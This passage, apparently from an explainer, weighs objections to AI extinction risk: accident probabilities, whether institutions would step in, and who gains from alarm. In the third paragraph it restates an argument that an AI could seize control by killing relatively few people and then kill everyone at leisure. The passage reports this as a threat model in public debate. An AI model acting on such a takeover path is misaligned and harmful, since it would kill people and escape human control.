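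Krueger's reply works particularly well for accidents, because the owners willingly provide the factories. But Xing's point also applies to accidents. If experts struggle to produce a particular property on purpose, a system looking for something else is unlikely to produce several deadly properties by chance. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a new material has a 1 in 100 chance of being deadly to people at low doses, the same chance of lasting for decades, and the same chance of showing no harm until it is widespread. If these chances are independent, only one material in a million would have all three properties.

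This might be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the properties may not be independent, as with CFCs, whose stability made them both useful and long-lasting. Second, if companies brought 10,000 such materials into use each year, there would be about a 1 per cent chance every year that at least one had all three properties. Xing's objection is strong against any single accident, but weaker if AI greatly increases the number of new products.

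The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, offers a different reply in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI would need to kill far fewer people to take control than to cause extinction. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, the AI could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else. This is a fair criticism of RAND's focus on killing everyone directly, but it doesn't apply to an accident, because nobody is trying to take control. The Observatory's complaint that RAND studied only three threats is more relevant, although a reader reasonably asked for a concrete example of another.

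### Would institutions stop it?

A second objection is that governments and other institutions would intervene before a disaster caused civilisation to collapse. In a separate analysis, RAND researchers concluded that AI is unlikely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight discourage escalation. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) argues that people could also use other powerful AI systems to defend themselves. He expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it.

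An AI's good intentions would not prevent an accident that it failed to foresee. Other AI systems might help considerably with the response, for example by tracing the cause of a crop failure or designing a treatment. But institutions work best when they can see a crisis coming, and these accidents begin with a product that seems safe. Protection also depends on governments keeping their existing safeguards. RAND's 2025 extinction study warned that its reassuring assessment of nuclear command systems could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

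Institutions that respond too late to avoid a disaster might still prevent extinction by protecting food supplies, isolating some communities and withdrawing the product. This objection is therefore stronger against the claim that an accident could cause extinction than against the claim that one could kill millions.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

In the same September 2026 article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, dismisses the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" and says they tempt the leading AI companies because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks". He is a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he knows at least one of these companies better than most critics do.

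AI companies can benefit if people think their products are powerful enough to end the world. But Business Today, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, points out that telling customers your product might be catastrophic is an odd way to sell it. Some of the people giving warnings also have little to gain from them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, even though this would be unlikely to help their careers.

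Companies also have reasons to understate the danger, since they want permission to keep building and selling. Their motives are a good reason to discount a dramatic announcement, but they don't show whether the danger is real. Guerrero-Saade's claim that the arguments are weak has to be judged separately from those motives.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more serious criticism. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong, and she thinks predictions of extinction fail this test. Coxon himself has said it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Forecasters can make more testable predictions about smaller events with deadlines. If AI has not caused a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, that will be some evidence against the view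 that one was likely by then. The claim that some undiscovered technology could ruin civilisation has no deadline, so evidence can count against it only by making particular steps in the argument less plausible.
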